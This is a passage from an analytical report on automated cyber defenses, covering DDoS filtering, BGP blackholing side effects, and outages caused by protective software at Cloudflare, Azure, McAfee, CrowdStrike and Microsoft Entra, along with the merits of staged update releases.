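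The software has more options for web requests. It can block them, limit their rate, or present a challenge, which is a test meant to separate browsers from attack programs. A real visitor who passes a challenge loses only a moment, so the break-even threshold for a challenge is lower than for a block.

According to Cloudflare, a filtering rule expires shortly after traffic stops matching it. This works well for a real attack, which ends. But if a rule matches harmless traffic by mistake, it would stay in place for as long as that traffic continues.

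Each server can act without waiting for agreement from the center. A second system, Gatebot, runs in the core of the network and handles large attacks that need coordination. When Yoachimik wrote, dosd had detected 98.6% of network-layer attacks over the preceding months, and its newer version was stopping 81% of HTTP attacks. These figures show how the work was divided among Cloudflare's systems, but they don't measure how many attacks all of the systems missed.

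Cloudflare's filter has a broader trigger than a Snort rule, because the software writes the pattern itself and no administrator could read it beforehand. Its actions are still few and mild, and it can't disable an account or disconnect a computer.

### How much legitimate traffic the filter drops

Cloudflare describes its fingerprints as precise enough to stop an attack without affecting legitimate traffic, but neither its report for the first half of 2026 nor Yoachimik's post gives a false-positive rate. The rate can't be worked out from the attack counts, because they include whatever the system classified as an attack. If dosd mistook a surge of shoppers for a flood, Cloudflare's statistics would include the surge as an attack it had stopped.

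Outsiders would have trouble measuring the error rate. A packet dropped at Cloudflare never reaches the customer's server, so it leaves no record there, and the visitor sees only a page that doesn't load. An independent test would need a known mixture of attack and legitimate traffic, and its result would depend on that mixture.

Filters are most likely to mistake harmless traffic for an attack when it is both sudden and uniform. A phone app that makes a million devices request the same file at midnight could look very much like a botnet. Cloudflare tells customers who experience a false positive to reduce the rule's sensitivity. They can set the rule to only log matches while they lower the sensitivity until it no longer matches, but they have to notice the mistake first. Cloudflare's *Training a million models per day to save customers of all sizes* (2024) also describes using anomaly detection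 to watch for novel attacks. This may find floods that no existing rule covers, but it risks more false positives.

### Always-on filtering and scrubbing centers

Cloudflare filters all the time, on the same servers that carry ordinary traffic. In the older arrangement, visitors reach the customer's network directly until an attack begins. The customer or a protection company then changes internet routes to send the traffic to a scrubbing center, a data center with equipment for filtering out floods. The center forwards the legitimate traffic to the customer's network, and the routes change back when the attack ends.

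Diversion means that for most of the year no other company handles the customer's traffic, and that a badly tuned filter can do harm only while it is in use. But filtering can't begin until a person or a program has noticed the attack and ordered the diversion, and the new routes have spread.

Of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare recorded in the first half of 2026, 90.6% ended in under ten minutes, and some record-breaking attacks lasted only 35 seconds. A filter that starts after three seconds still stops more than 90% of a 35-second attack, while diverting traffic, if it takes five minutes, would start after the attack had ended. Cloudflare concludes that people have no practical opportunity to intervene and that on-demand protection is too slow. It also says that a brief flood can disturb routing and cause applications to time out, so services may need hours or days to recover.

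Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of protection, although its basic filtering is free. Some independent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *A First Joint Look at DoS Attacks and BGP Blackholing* (Jonker, Pras and colleagues, 2018) covers attacks observed worldwide from 2015 to 2018. About 71% of those that bounced off other servers lasted ten minutes or less, as did about 56% of direct floods with forged sender addresses. The years and methods differ from Cloudflare's. A sizable minority of the attacks lasted long enough for diversion to help. Software can also order diversion without waiting for a person, in which case the delay depends mainly on detection and routing.

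Very large attacks are rare. Of the 23.2 million network-layer attacks Cloudflare counted in the first half of 2026, 935 exceeded 1 Tbps, or about one in 25,000, and 805 of those came in the second quarter. Almost 97% of all the attacks stayed below 500 Mbps. The largest flood Cloudflare had reported by the end of 2025 reached 31.4 Tbps, more than four times as large as the 7.3 Tbps attack earlier that year. Cloudflare says its network has a capacity of 500 Tbps.

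The pattern changed again in the third quarter. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) reports a 208% rise in short bursts. *Aantal kleine DDoS-aanvallen stijgt, grote aanvallen nemen af* (2026), a Dutch summary of the same data, defines these as attacks under ten minutes and under 1 Gbps. It reports an average of 8,226 network-layer attacks an hour, up from 5,343 in the first half of the year, while attacks above 1 Tbps fell by almost 69% from the previous quarter. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets may explain the drop in very large attacks. That drop somewhat weakens the case for enormous capacity, but shorter, more frequent attacks strengthen the case for software that acts by itself.

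Always-on filtering also makes the customer depend on the filtering company at all times, a drawback that attack statistics don't show. Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025 made many customers' websites unreachable, although no attack was involved. A customer that diverted its traffic only during attacks would have avoided both outages.

### Blackholing and its side effects

A network that can neither filter a flood nor carry it can blackhole the address under attack, a cruder defense in which neighboring networks discard all traffic to that address. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The victim's network requests blackholing by sending its neighbors a BGP announcement for the address with a special tag. In the online-shop example, this is equivalent to filtering with a fingerprint that matches everything sent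 to the shop.

Blackholing sacrifices one customer to protect the others. If a hosting company has a thousand customers behind one connection and a flood against one of them fills it, all thousand go offline. Blackholing the target brings the other 999 back. The method is also cheap and widely available. *Inferring BGP Blackholing Activity in the Internet* found hundreds of networks, including some large carriers, and about 50 internet exchanges involved in it.

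Jonker and colleagues were the first to compare blackholes with attacks on a large scale, using data from 1,100 days between March 2015 and March 2018. They detected some attacks by watching a large block of unused internet addresses. When an attacker floods a victim with packets from random forged addresses, the victim replies to those addresses, and about one reply in 256 lands in the block. They detected other attacks with 24 decoy servers that attackers tried to bounce traffic off. Together the two methods recorded 28 million attacks. The researchers compared these with 1.3 million blackholing events visible in public routing data and found that a blackhole followed 456,000 of the attacks within a day.

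The network activated 44.4% of these blackholes within one minute of the start of the attack and 84.2% within ten minutes. Few teams of people could respond that fast so often, so the researchers inferred that software was detecting the attacks and ordering the blackholes.

Ending blackholes took much longer than activating them. For attacks that bounced off other servers, about a quarter of the blackholes were still in place three hours after the attack had stopped, and 3.9% were still there after a day. Jonker and colleagues suspected that recovery was less automated than activation, and called the result a sort of self-inflicted denial of service. Part of the difficulty is that a blackhole discards all traffic upstream, so the victim can't tell whether the attack is continuing. The operator has to lift the blackhole to find out, and restore it if the attack is still under way.

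Very weak attacks also led to blackholes. In 13.1% of the blackholed attacks with forged senders, the unused block received at most one reply per second. Since the block covers 1/256 of the address space, this implies about 256 packets per second, or roughly 3 Mbps if each packet has 1,500 bytes, far below the 100 Mbps that Cloudflare considers enough to overwhelm a website. The 3 Mbps figure is a lower bound, because victims don't reply to every packet. Some victims may also have faced a second attack that used real sender addresses, which neither method could detect. If 3 Mbps is enough to start a blackhole, an attacker can take a site offline with very little traffic by triggering the site's own defenses.

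The researchers then looked for services at the blackholed addresses. They found 754,000 websites over the three years, 0.33% of those they tracked under .com, .net and .org. Of these sites, 87.4% had no other address that visitors could have used. They also found 154,000 mail servers, 98% of them without an alternative. Mail usually survives a blackhole because the sending server retries for days, whereas a website visitor may leave. These figures count exposed services, not failed visits or messages.

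In *Down the Black Hole*, Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues (2019) studied a large European internet exchange, where hundreds of networks connect to one another, for 104 days from September 2018 to January 2019. They recorded every blackhole request sent through the exchange's central server and sampled one in every 10,000 packets. Because operators lift and restore blackholes to check on an attack, the researchers grouped 400,000 requests into about 34,000 events.

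Only a third of these events followed a traffic spike within the previous hour. The other two-thirds were not necessarily false positives, because the researchers had no sampled packets from the three days before 46% of events, and an attack may have arrived by a route that did not cross the exchange. Jonker and colleagues matched a similar share, 27.8%, to attacks, but they couldn't see every kind of attack either. Nobody has established what most of the remaining blackholes were for. Nawrocki and colleagues suspected that operators had set some of them by hand and forgotten them. Fewer than ten sampled packets appeared in 13% of all events, and some of those blackholes lasted for the whole study.

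The blackholes also worked less well than expected: on average, only half of the packets sent to a blackholed address were discarded. Routers are usually set to reject announcements that cover fewer than 256 addresses, and a blackhole normally covers just one, so many networks ignored the request and kept sending traffic. Of the 100 networks that sent the most traffic to such addresses, 32 discarded nearly all of it and 55 discarded almost none. Whether a legitimate visitor could reach the victim therefore depended on the visitor's internet provider. When a blackhole covered a full block of 256 addresses, the typical share discarded rose to 97%, but this may also take up to 255 uninvolved addresses offline.

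Neither study gives the share of legitimate traffic that blackholes discard, though in principle it is 100% in every network that honors the request. Nawrocki and colleagues tried to estimate the actual losses for about 1,000 servers whose normal traffic was regular enough to recognize. They found 300 events with losses of up to a million packets. These counts are upper limits because some of the packets may have belonged to the attack. They gave no percentage because the attack traffic was so large that any legitimate share would look tiny.

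Much of this loss was avoidable. The researchers simulated a filter that discarded only traffic from the protocols attackers commonly abuse for bouncing, and it would have been enough in 90% of the events that clearly involved an attack. An operator can also ask only selected neighbors to discard traffic, but hardly anyone at the exchange did so. The researchers concluded that keeping the victim reachable was not a high priority for those who used blackholing. That makes sense because the network operator decides whether to blackhole an address and benefits from doing so, while the customer at that address bears most of the harm.

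### The Azure outage of July 2024

On July 30, 2024, Azure's automatic protection stopped an attack and then caused an outage while returning to normal. Between 11:45 and 19:43 UTC, some customers had trouble reaching Microsoft services worldwide. The main failure was in Azure Front Door, which carries web traffic for Microsoft and its customers, and in a related content delivery service. INCIBE's *DDoS cyberattack affects several Microsoft services* lists other affected services that depended on these two, including parts of Microsoft 365 and the Azure portal, where customers manage their cloud systems.

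Microsoft's explanation changed several times, starting with an unexpected "usage spike". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont attributed the outage to a denial-of-service attack, according to The Stack, and Microsoft later confirmed that an attack had initially triggered it. Microsoft added that "an error in the implementation of our defenses" seemed to have made the attack's effects worse, which suggests that a filter responded poorly to the attack.

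According to the preliminary review reproduced in Boltrics' *Azure Accessibility Issues* (2024), the flood lasted from 10:15 to 10:45, and the protection service filtered it with little effect on customers. An hour after the flood ended, the service began returning traffic to its usual routes. At one European site, a local power outage had disrupted the link to the system that controls the routes, so they did not change and European traffic kept passing through the protection service. This would have been harmless by itself, but an unrelated configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe to the same place, and the combined load caused congestion.

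The timeline of a later review, in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), adds the device that would not stop:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | The outage begins as the protection service disengages |
| 11:47 | Microsoft's staff detect a problem with the Azure portal |
| 12:10 | Monitoring links it to a network fault at one site in Europe |
| 12:55 | Engineers confirm congestion and begin to reroute traffic |
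| 13:58 | Rerouting has ended most of the disruption |
| 16:15 | Engineers find a European device that still attracts traffic after a command to stop |
| 16:58 | They order the control system to repeat its commands, but it can't reach the device |
| 17:50 | They begin to remove the device from the network |
| 19:32 | They finish removing it |
| 19:43 | Service returns to normal |

The later account probably describes the same failure as the preliminary one in more detail, since a device cut off from its control system can't carry out new commands. Both accounts show that the first statement was misleading. There was an error in the defenses, but the filter had worked, and the attack that the error supposedly amplified had been over for an hour when the disruption began. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Disruption Analysis* (2024), based on the company's monitoring from outside Microsoft, also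 dates the start of the disruption to about 11:45.

The protection stayed active after it should have stopped. It did not fail open, since it went on handling traffic, or fail closed, since it was not designed to block everything. Diversion makes this kind of failure possible because routes must change when an attack starts and again when it ends, a second step that filtering always in the path does not need.

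Requiring human approval would probably not have prevented the outage. The attack was over, so an engineer asked to approve the return to normal routes would have been right to do so. Microsoft lacked a reliable way to confirm that every device had carried out the command. One of its planned repairs was better monitoring for protection systems that still handle traffic but have lost contact with their controls. People were essential to the recovery, but they needed more than two hours to end most of the disruption and almost eight hours to end all of it.

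The configuration error caused a fault at one European site to affect several regions. The first repair Microsoft completed was adding the missing configuration, so that trouble with the protection in one region would not spread to others. IsDown's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024) records that Microsoft also advised customers to design programs that wait longer before each retry of a failed connection. An immediate retry would probably have met the same congestion.

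### The Cloudflare outage of March 2013

Eleven years earlier, Cloudflare's whole network went down even though a person came between the analysis and the action. In *Today's Outage Post Mortem*, written the same day, chief executive Matthew Prince explains that attackers were flooding a customer's DNS servers. An internal tool called the attack profiler analyzed the flood and suggested a signature matching packets between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long.

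No such packets existed, because the length field in a standard (IPv4) packet has 16 bits and can't hold a number above 65,535. The average packet on the internet had 500 to 600 bytes, and Cloudflare's network accepted none above 4,470. But a member of the operations team followed normal practice and added a rule to drop packets of the size given in the profiler's output.

Cloudflare distributed filtering rules with Flowspec, an extension of BGP that sends them to many routers at once. One rule should have had no effect because no packet could match it, but the routers that received it used up all their memory and crashed. At 09:47 UTC all 23 of Cloudflare's data centers went offline, along with every website that depended on them.

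Recovery was slow because many routers did not restart automatically and engineers could not reach them remotely. The few data centers that came back received the entire network's traffic and failed again. Staff removed the rule and called the data centers, in 14 countries, to have people there restart the routers by hand. They restored all services by 10:49.

An engineer posting to the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list identified where the error could have been caught. The profiler produced an absurd result, the operator did not notice, and the router software failed to reject the rule. A bug in the software then crashed the routers.

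Human approval failed here partly because the routine was to copy the profiler's suggestion without checking it independently, even though the operator had all the information needed to reject the rule. Software could have checked the packet length better by refusing any value above the network's maximum. Even a careful reviewer might not have foreseen the danger. A reviewer who asked whether the rule could block legitimate traffic would have correctly concluded that it could not. The harm came from how the routers processed the rule, which only a test on a router would have revealed.

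Manual work also produces errors. Prince's *Post Mortem* describes an earlier outage in which staff who had been fighting a large attack through the night applied a rate limit wrongly. A useful comparison therefore has to consider particular checks, such as a size limit or a trial on one router, and not just whether people or software do the work.

Trying the rule in one data center first would have limited the outage more than a better reviewer would have. The routers there would have crashed, but most customers would hardly have noticed. Cloudflare regularly shut down individual data centers for maintenance, and anycast moved their traffic to the next nearest one. After the outage, Prince said the company would consider sending rules only to the data centers that needed them.

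The US carrier CenturyLink had similar trouble on August 30, 2020, when it lost much of its network for more than four hours. On its status page, CenturyLink attributed the outage to a Flowspec rule. Prince (2020), in *August 30th 2020*, reported that global internet traffic fell by 3.5%. He suggested that the rule may have blocked BGP, the protocol that delivers Flowspec rules. The routers would then have repeatedly lost the connection that carried the rule, dropped the rule, reconnected and received it again. He wrote before CenturyLink had published its own analysis and presented this as speculation. If he was right, the rule also made it harder for the engineers to log in and remove it.

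By then Cloudflare had stopped using Flowspec. The fingerprints that dosd generates can take effect on the server that detected the attack, so a bad one need not reach every router. But people at Cloudflare still write and distribute the more general rules that govern detection, and those can affect the whole network. Cloudflare (2024) reported that a new DDoS rule increased errors and delays for customers on June 20, 2024. Processes on its servers became stuck, and at the peak 3.45% of web requests worldwide returned an error. Engineers brought the error rate back to normal by 19:27, mainly by moving traffic and restarting services. They did not identify the new rule as the likely cause until two minutes later, and they disabled it at 19:34.

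## Four outages caused by protective software, 2010 to 2025

Protective software needs deep access to the systems it guards and frequent updates to keep up with attackers, so a small mistake can cause a large outage. This happened at McAfee in April 2010, CrowdStrike in July 2024, Microsoft in April 2025 and Cloudflare in November 2025. No attack caused any of the four outages.

The software failed in three ways. McAfee's antivirus program reached a wrong verdict and acted on it. CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's programs crashed and stopped everything that depended on them, so in effect they failed closed. At Microsoft, one automated system misread the output of another. More accurate detection could have prevented McAfee's outage but not CrowdStrike's, because CrowdStrike's software never reached a verdict.

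### McAfee quarantines part of Windows

Antivirus programs compare files with signatures of known malware, much as Snort compares traffic with rules. McAfee, a large US antivirus company, released new signatures about once a day in numbered DAT files. It released DAT 5958 at 6 am Pacific time on April 21, 2010. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, a new signature matched svchost.exe, a program that runs many Windows background services. The antivirus software wrongly identified the file as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a and quarantined it, moving it where Windows could not run it. Many computers then restarted repeatedly, and others lost their network connection.

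Malware often injects itself into svchost.exe, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted, so it was reasonable to look for malware there. But the software removed the file on a single signature match. By the break-even rule, removing a file that Windows can't work without requires much stronger evidence than removing a downloaded game.

Testing should have caught the error, since the signature failed on an ordinary version of Windows with no unusual settings. McAfee blamed a change to the computers on which it tested new signatures. According to a customer's account of a briefing by McAfee's chief executive and one of its engineers (404 Tech Support, 2010), an engineer with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match a government defense customer's, and nobody changed it back. As a result, the tests missed the problem on Service Pack 3.

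McAfee withdrew the file from its corporate download servers within five hours of its release. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) advised users to check that they had the corrected DAT 5959 or later. But a new signature file couldn't help a computer that had already lost its network connection. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that companies used a central program, ePolicy Orchestrator, to send signatures to all their machines. The program appears to have spread the bad file faster, and it could not repair the affected machines because it could no longer reach them.

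Staff therefore had to visit the affected machines. McAfee wrote a repair tool that suppressed the false detection and restored svchost.exe. In instructions reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, the company warned users not to restart before running the tool. Some machines could not use USB devices either, so staff could not transfer the tool to them on a USB drive. McAfee later offered to pay customers' reasonable repair costs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

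The scale of the outage is uncertain. CIO's *McAfee's DAT 5958 debacle goes on* reported McAfee's estimate that the error affected about 0.5% of its corporate customers. That percentage counts companies, not computers, so a firm with 20,000 broken machines counts the same as a firm with 20.

### CrowdStrike crashes 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on each of a customer's computers, where it looks for attacks and can block them. On Windows, part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can observe every program as it starts and stop malicious ones. But a fault in the kernel brings down the whole machine, whereas one in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

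CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program and, between releases, sending out data files called Rapid Response Content. These files contain patterns of suspicious behavior written by CrowdStrike's engineers and are separate from the AI models that the sensor also uses. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update of July 19, 2024, was meant only to gather data on new attack techniques.

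CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a pattern definition and the sensor's code. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition listed 21 fields, each of which could set a condition, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to check against those conditions.

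For five months the mismatch did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up a 21st value. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released a pattern with a real condition in that field. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

The mismatch had passed every check:

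| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields defined with the number of values supplied |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test | The test pattern accepted any value |
| Validation of the new file | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Earlier live releases | All of them used a wildcard in the last field |

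The number of checks made the process look safer than it was. Three of the five missed the same kind of error, so passing a second of these three reduced the remaining risk very little. Microsoft's certification program for Windows drivers did not help either, because it tests each new version of the sensor with the data files current at the time, and CrowdStrike releases later files without recertification.

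The faulty file reached Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. It disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and hospitals. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

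Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that also starts early. An affected machine could therefore crash again before downloading a corrected file. GeekWire reported that the standard remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file.

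Somebody usually had to do this at the machine itself. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, made the job harder because it can require a recovery key to unlock the disk. A company that kept its recovery keys on a server that had also crashed had to repair that server first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covered one attempt to get around the key requirement. By the evening of July 29, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before. CrowdStrike typically sees this number vary by about 1% from week to week, so by this measure recovery was nearly complete.

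CrowdStrike addressed each failed check. By July 25 it had added code that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and by July 27 its build tools compared the two numbers. It scheduled corrected sensors for August 9 and a stricter validator for August 19. It also began releasing new patterns in stages and gave customers more control over when and where to receive them.

These repairs all leave the driver in the kernel, where another fault could crash the machine. In August 2024 CrowdStrike wrote that Windows still needed significant work before it could support a robust security product that did not rely on a kernel driver for at least some of its functions.

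### Microsoft locks accounts over a leak that it caused itself

Entra ID is a Microsoft service that many organizations use to manage accounts and logins. When a user logs in, the service issues a refresh token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in without entering the password again. Anyone who steals a working token may be able to use the account, so Microsoft normally logs only information about tokens, not the tokens themselves.

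In April 2025 a mistake in those logs led to locked accounts. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's statement to customers and describes what happened to the author's own account. Together they give this chain:

1. Microsoft's systems recorded the full refresh tokens of a small percentage of users.
2. Microsoft discovered this on Friday, April 18, corrected the logging and started to invalidate the tokens as a precaution.
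3. The invalidation procedure inadvertently generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, the part of the service that looks for compromised accounts. The alerts indicated that the users' credentials might have leaked.
4. Entra ID Protection added the users to its list of risky accounts.
5. Entra ID refused their logins because of that risk.

Invalidating a token normally means only that the user has to log in again. In this case, the false alert prevented the user from doing so. Each system's response was appropriate to its input, but Entra ID Protection could not distinguish Microsoft's maintenance from evidence of theft.

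According to the audit log, a Microsoft process added an application called MACE Credential Revocation to the author's organization at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday, April 19. MACE stands for Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange, which distributes notifications of leaked credentials. At 05:01 the application invalidated his older refresh tokens. He discovered the problem that morning when he could not log in to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program.

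The date and cause of the alerts remain unclear. Microsoft dated them to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, April 20, but the author's account was blocked during the same hours a day earlier, so Microsoft may have given the wrong date. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that Microsoft blamed the new application, but in the statement it quotes, Microsoft blamed the invalidation procedure. Both explanations could be true if Microsoft used the application to carry out the procedure, although the statement does not mention the application.

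Microsoft did not say how many accounts it had locked. The author found only one in his organization, while other administrators reported several in theirs. He suspected a false positive but reset his password as a precaution, which unblocked the account. Users could do this themselves if their organization had set up self-service resets, but others had to find an administrator during the Easter weekend. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem that would have explained the alerts.

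In its statement, Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorized access to the tokens. It did not announce any change to stop its maintenance from triggering such alerts again. One possible fix is to attach a reason to every invalidation, so that Entra ID Protection can ignore those Microsoft orders as a precaution.

### Cloudflare's bot detector stops web traffic

Many of Cloudflare's customers use its Bot Management product to keep bots, or automated programs, off their websites. A machine-learning model gives each web request a score, and a low score means the request probably came from a bot. Customers write their own rules for handling low scores. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request used to calculate the score. Software regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in Cloudflare's network, so that the model can respond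 to new kinds of bots.

Cloudflare (2025) explains how this file caused the outage of November 18. Engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list of features, which let its users see some previously hidden underlying tables. The program that builds the file requested the names of all columns in a table without specifying the database. After the change it received duplicates, and the file grew beyond 200 features.

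The proxy, the program that carries customers' web traffic, set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so the model was using. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain how that exceeded the limit.) When the proxy received the oversized file, the code that checked the limit did not handle the error, and the proxy failed. Visitors to customers' websites saw an error page. Axios (2025) listed Canva, Politico, its own site and Downdetector, which tracks outages, among those affected.

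| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff reduce the effect by routing two internal services around the current proxy |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an older one |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
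| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Software detected the problem within three minutes, but staff took about two hours to find the cause, partly because Cloudflare was changing the database gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered the query, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. This looked more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down, and staff suspected a very large denial-of-service attack.

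Customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel generally could not change their settings, because logging in required Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had failed too. Security controls also kept some of Cloudflare's staff from the tools they needed.

The same file had a different effect on Cloudflare's older proxy, which still served some customers. This proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which meant only that the detector had not worked. Customers' rules against bots treated the zeros as real scores and blocked large numbers of human visitors, so one automated system had again misinterpreted another's output. Customers on the older proxy without such rules noticed nothing.

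### The firewall outage of December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare failed again while trying to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were increasing how much of each web request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They introduced this change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off using a second system that reaches every server within seconds.

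Switching the tool off exposed a long-standing bug in the older proxy. The code correctly skipped the test rules but then tried to process their results, which did not exist. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC on December 5, this caused errors for customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that enlarging the inspection limit was exactly what customers would want a protection company to do. The switch that triggered the bug was also a safety feature, designed to disable faulty rules.

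### Autonomous decisions and automatic distribution

In some of these cases, software automatically acted against a file, an account or a visitor. In others, it only delivered a file or a setting, and the damage came from a crash.

| Case | Kind of failure | Did software decide to act? |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Wrong verdict | Yes, each computer quarantined the file by itself |
| CrowdStrike | Crash | No, the update was only gathering data |
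| Entra ID | One system misread another | Yes, the service classified accounts as risky and blocked them |
| Cloudflare, November, newer proxy | Crash | No, the proxy failed before it could judge the traffic |
| Cloudflare, November, older proxy | One system misread another | Yes, customers' rules blocked visitors |
| Cloudflare, December | Crash | No, engineers made the change and software distributed it |

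CrowdStrike's outage, the largest of the four by known number of machines, is therefore weak evidence against letting software decide when to respond to an attack. A version of Falcon that only raised alerts and asked an analyst before every action would have crashed too. The outage is much better evidence about the risk of putting one company's program into the kernel of millions of machines and updating all of them within minutes. Buyers of autonomous response usually also take on that risk.

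Human approval would have made the most difference at McAfee. An administrator who saw the same virus reported in the same Windows file on a thousand computers, within minutes of an update, would probably have become suspicious. Approval might have made less difference at Microsoft, because the alerts came from a trusted source and did not show that maintenance had caused them. An administrator who believed them would have blocked the accounts too.

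Software could also check how many machines report the same problem at once. Many identical detections after an update can mean either a fast-spreading attack or a bad signature. If the flagged file is part of Windows and has not changed for months, a bad signature is more likely.

### Fast updates and staged release

The case for sending updates everywhere at once is that it protects every customer sooner. If a company releases protection against a new attack to 1% of its customers first, the other 99% remain exposed while they wait. After its outage, CrowdStrike defended frequent updates, saying they let security products adapt quickly to new threats. Cloudflare gave the same reason for refreshing its bot detector every few minutes.

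Under staged release, the company sends an update to a small group of machines, checks for crashes or a jump in detections, and continues to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a representative 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

A simple comparison shows when staging is worth the delay. Let q be the probability that an update has a serious fault that the first group would reveal, H the harm if the faulty update reached everyone, s the share of machines in the first group, and D the expected harm from making the rest wait. Staging is worthwhile when

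q(1 − s)H > D.

Suppose one update in 10,000 has such a fault, the harm would be 1,000,000 units of money, and the first group contains 1% of the machines. The left side is then 0.0001 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 99. If an hour's delay costs 1 because the update only gathers data, as CrowdStrike's did, staging is clearly better. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update protects against, an hour's delay may cost 500, and the company should not wait that long.

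It can still use a short stage, though. If the cost of delay grows evenly, a ten-minute stage costs about 83, which is less than 99. Ten minutes may be enough to catch a fault that shows up at once. Cloudflare's automated systems detected both the November and December outages within about three minutes. The company also would not have needed to find the cause before acting, because software can restore the previous version as soon as errors rise in the first group.

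Staging has limits. A first group with no computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 would have missed the fault in McAfee's signature, just as McAfee's altered test environment did. Staging one change also does not protect against another that goes out everywhere at once. On November 18, Cloudflare was changing its database gradually, but it sent every resulting bad file to the whole network, so the gradual change only made the fault harder to diagnose. In December, it staged the larger inspection limit but not the switch it flipped during that rollout.

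Both CrowdStrike and Cloudflare handled software more cautiously than data. CrowdStrike had each new sensor certified, but not each new pattern file. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, while configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Data can cause a program to run code that nobody has tested, even though it seems less dangerous because it contains no instructions. Cloudflare conceded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

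Customers can stage updates themselves if the product allows it. After the McAfee outage, a reader told the SANS Internet Storm Center that his organization tried new signatures on a small pilot group before sending them to larger ones. Securosis wrote that instead of installing updates immediately, a company could test each one, which takes a lot of work when several arrive in a day, or wait a day or two for reports of trouble. Waiting would have avoided the McAfee problem but lengthened exposure to new malware. Securosis thought there was no right answer and observed that most organizations chose the fastest protection. Vendors can stage updates better because they can observe failures across all their customers, and each customer then waits minutes or hours instead of days.

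### Whether Cloudflare kept its promises

On December 19, 2025, Cloudflare announced a program called Code Orange: Fail Small and gave it priority over all other work. The company promised to release configuration changes in stages, make its services fail in safer ways and improve emergency access for staff by the end of March 2026.

The program itself caused an outage before that date, in February 2026. Engineers were automating the risky manual task of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new cleanup software queried for blocks awaiting deletion but left a value in the query empty, so it received a list of every customer's blocks and started deleting them.

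An engineer stopped the cleanup program after 50 minutes, by which time it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Services that used these addresses became unreachable. The program worked through the list gradually, which saved the other three-quarters, but nothing halted it automatically. Restoring the last blocks took until 23:03 UTC. (Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour more than its own timeline shows from the first withdrawal.)

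Cloudflare had not yet applied its promised staged release and quick rollback to this system. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), an effort to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. Cloudflare then planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that withdraw addresses too quickly or too broadly.

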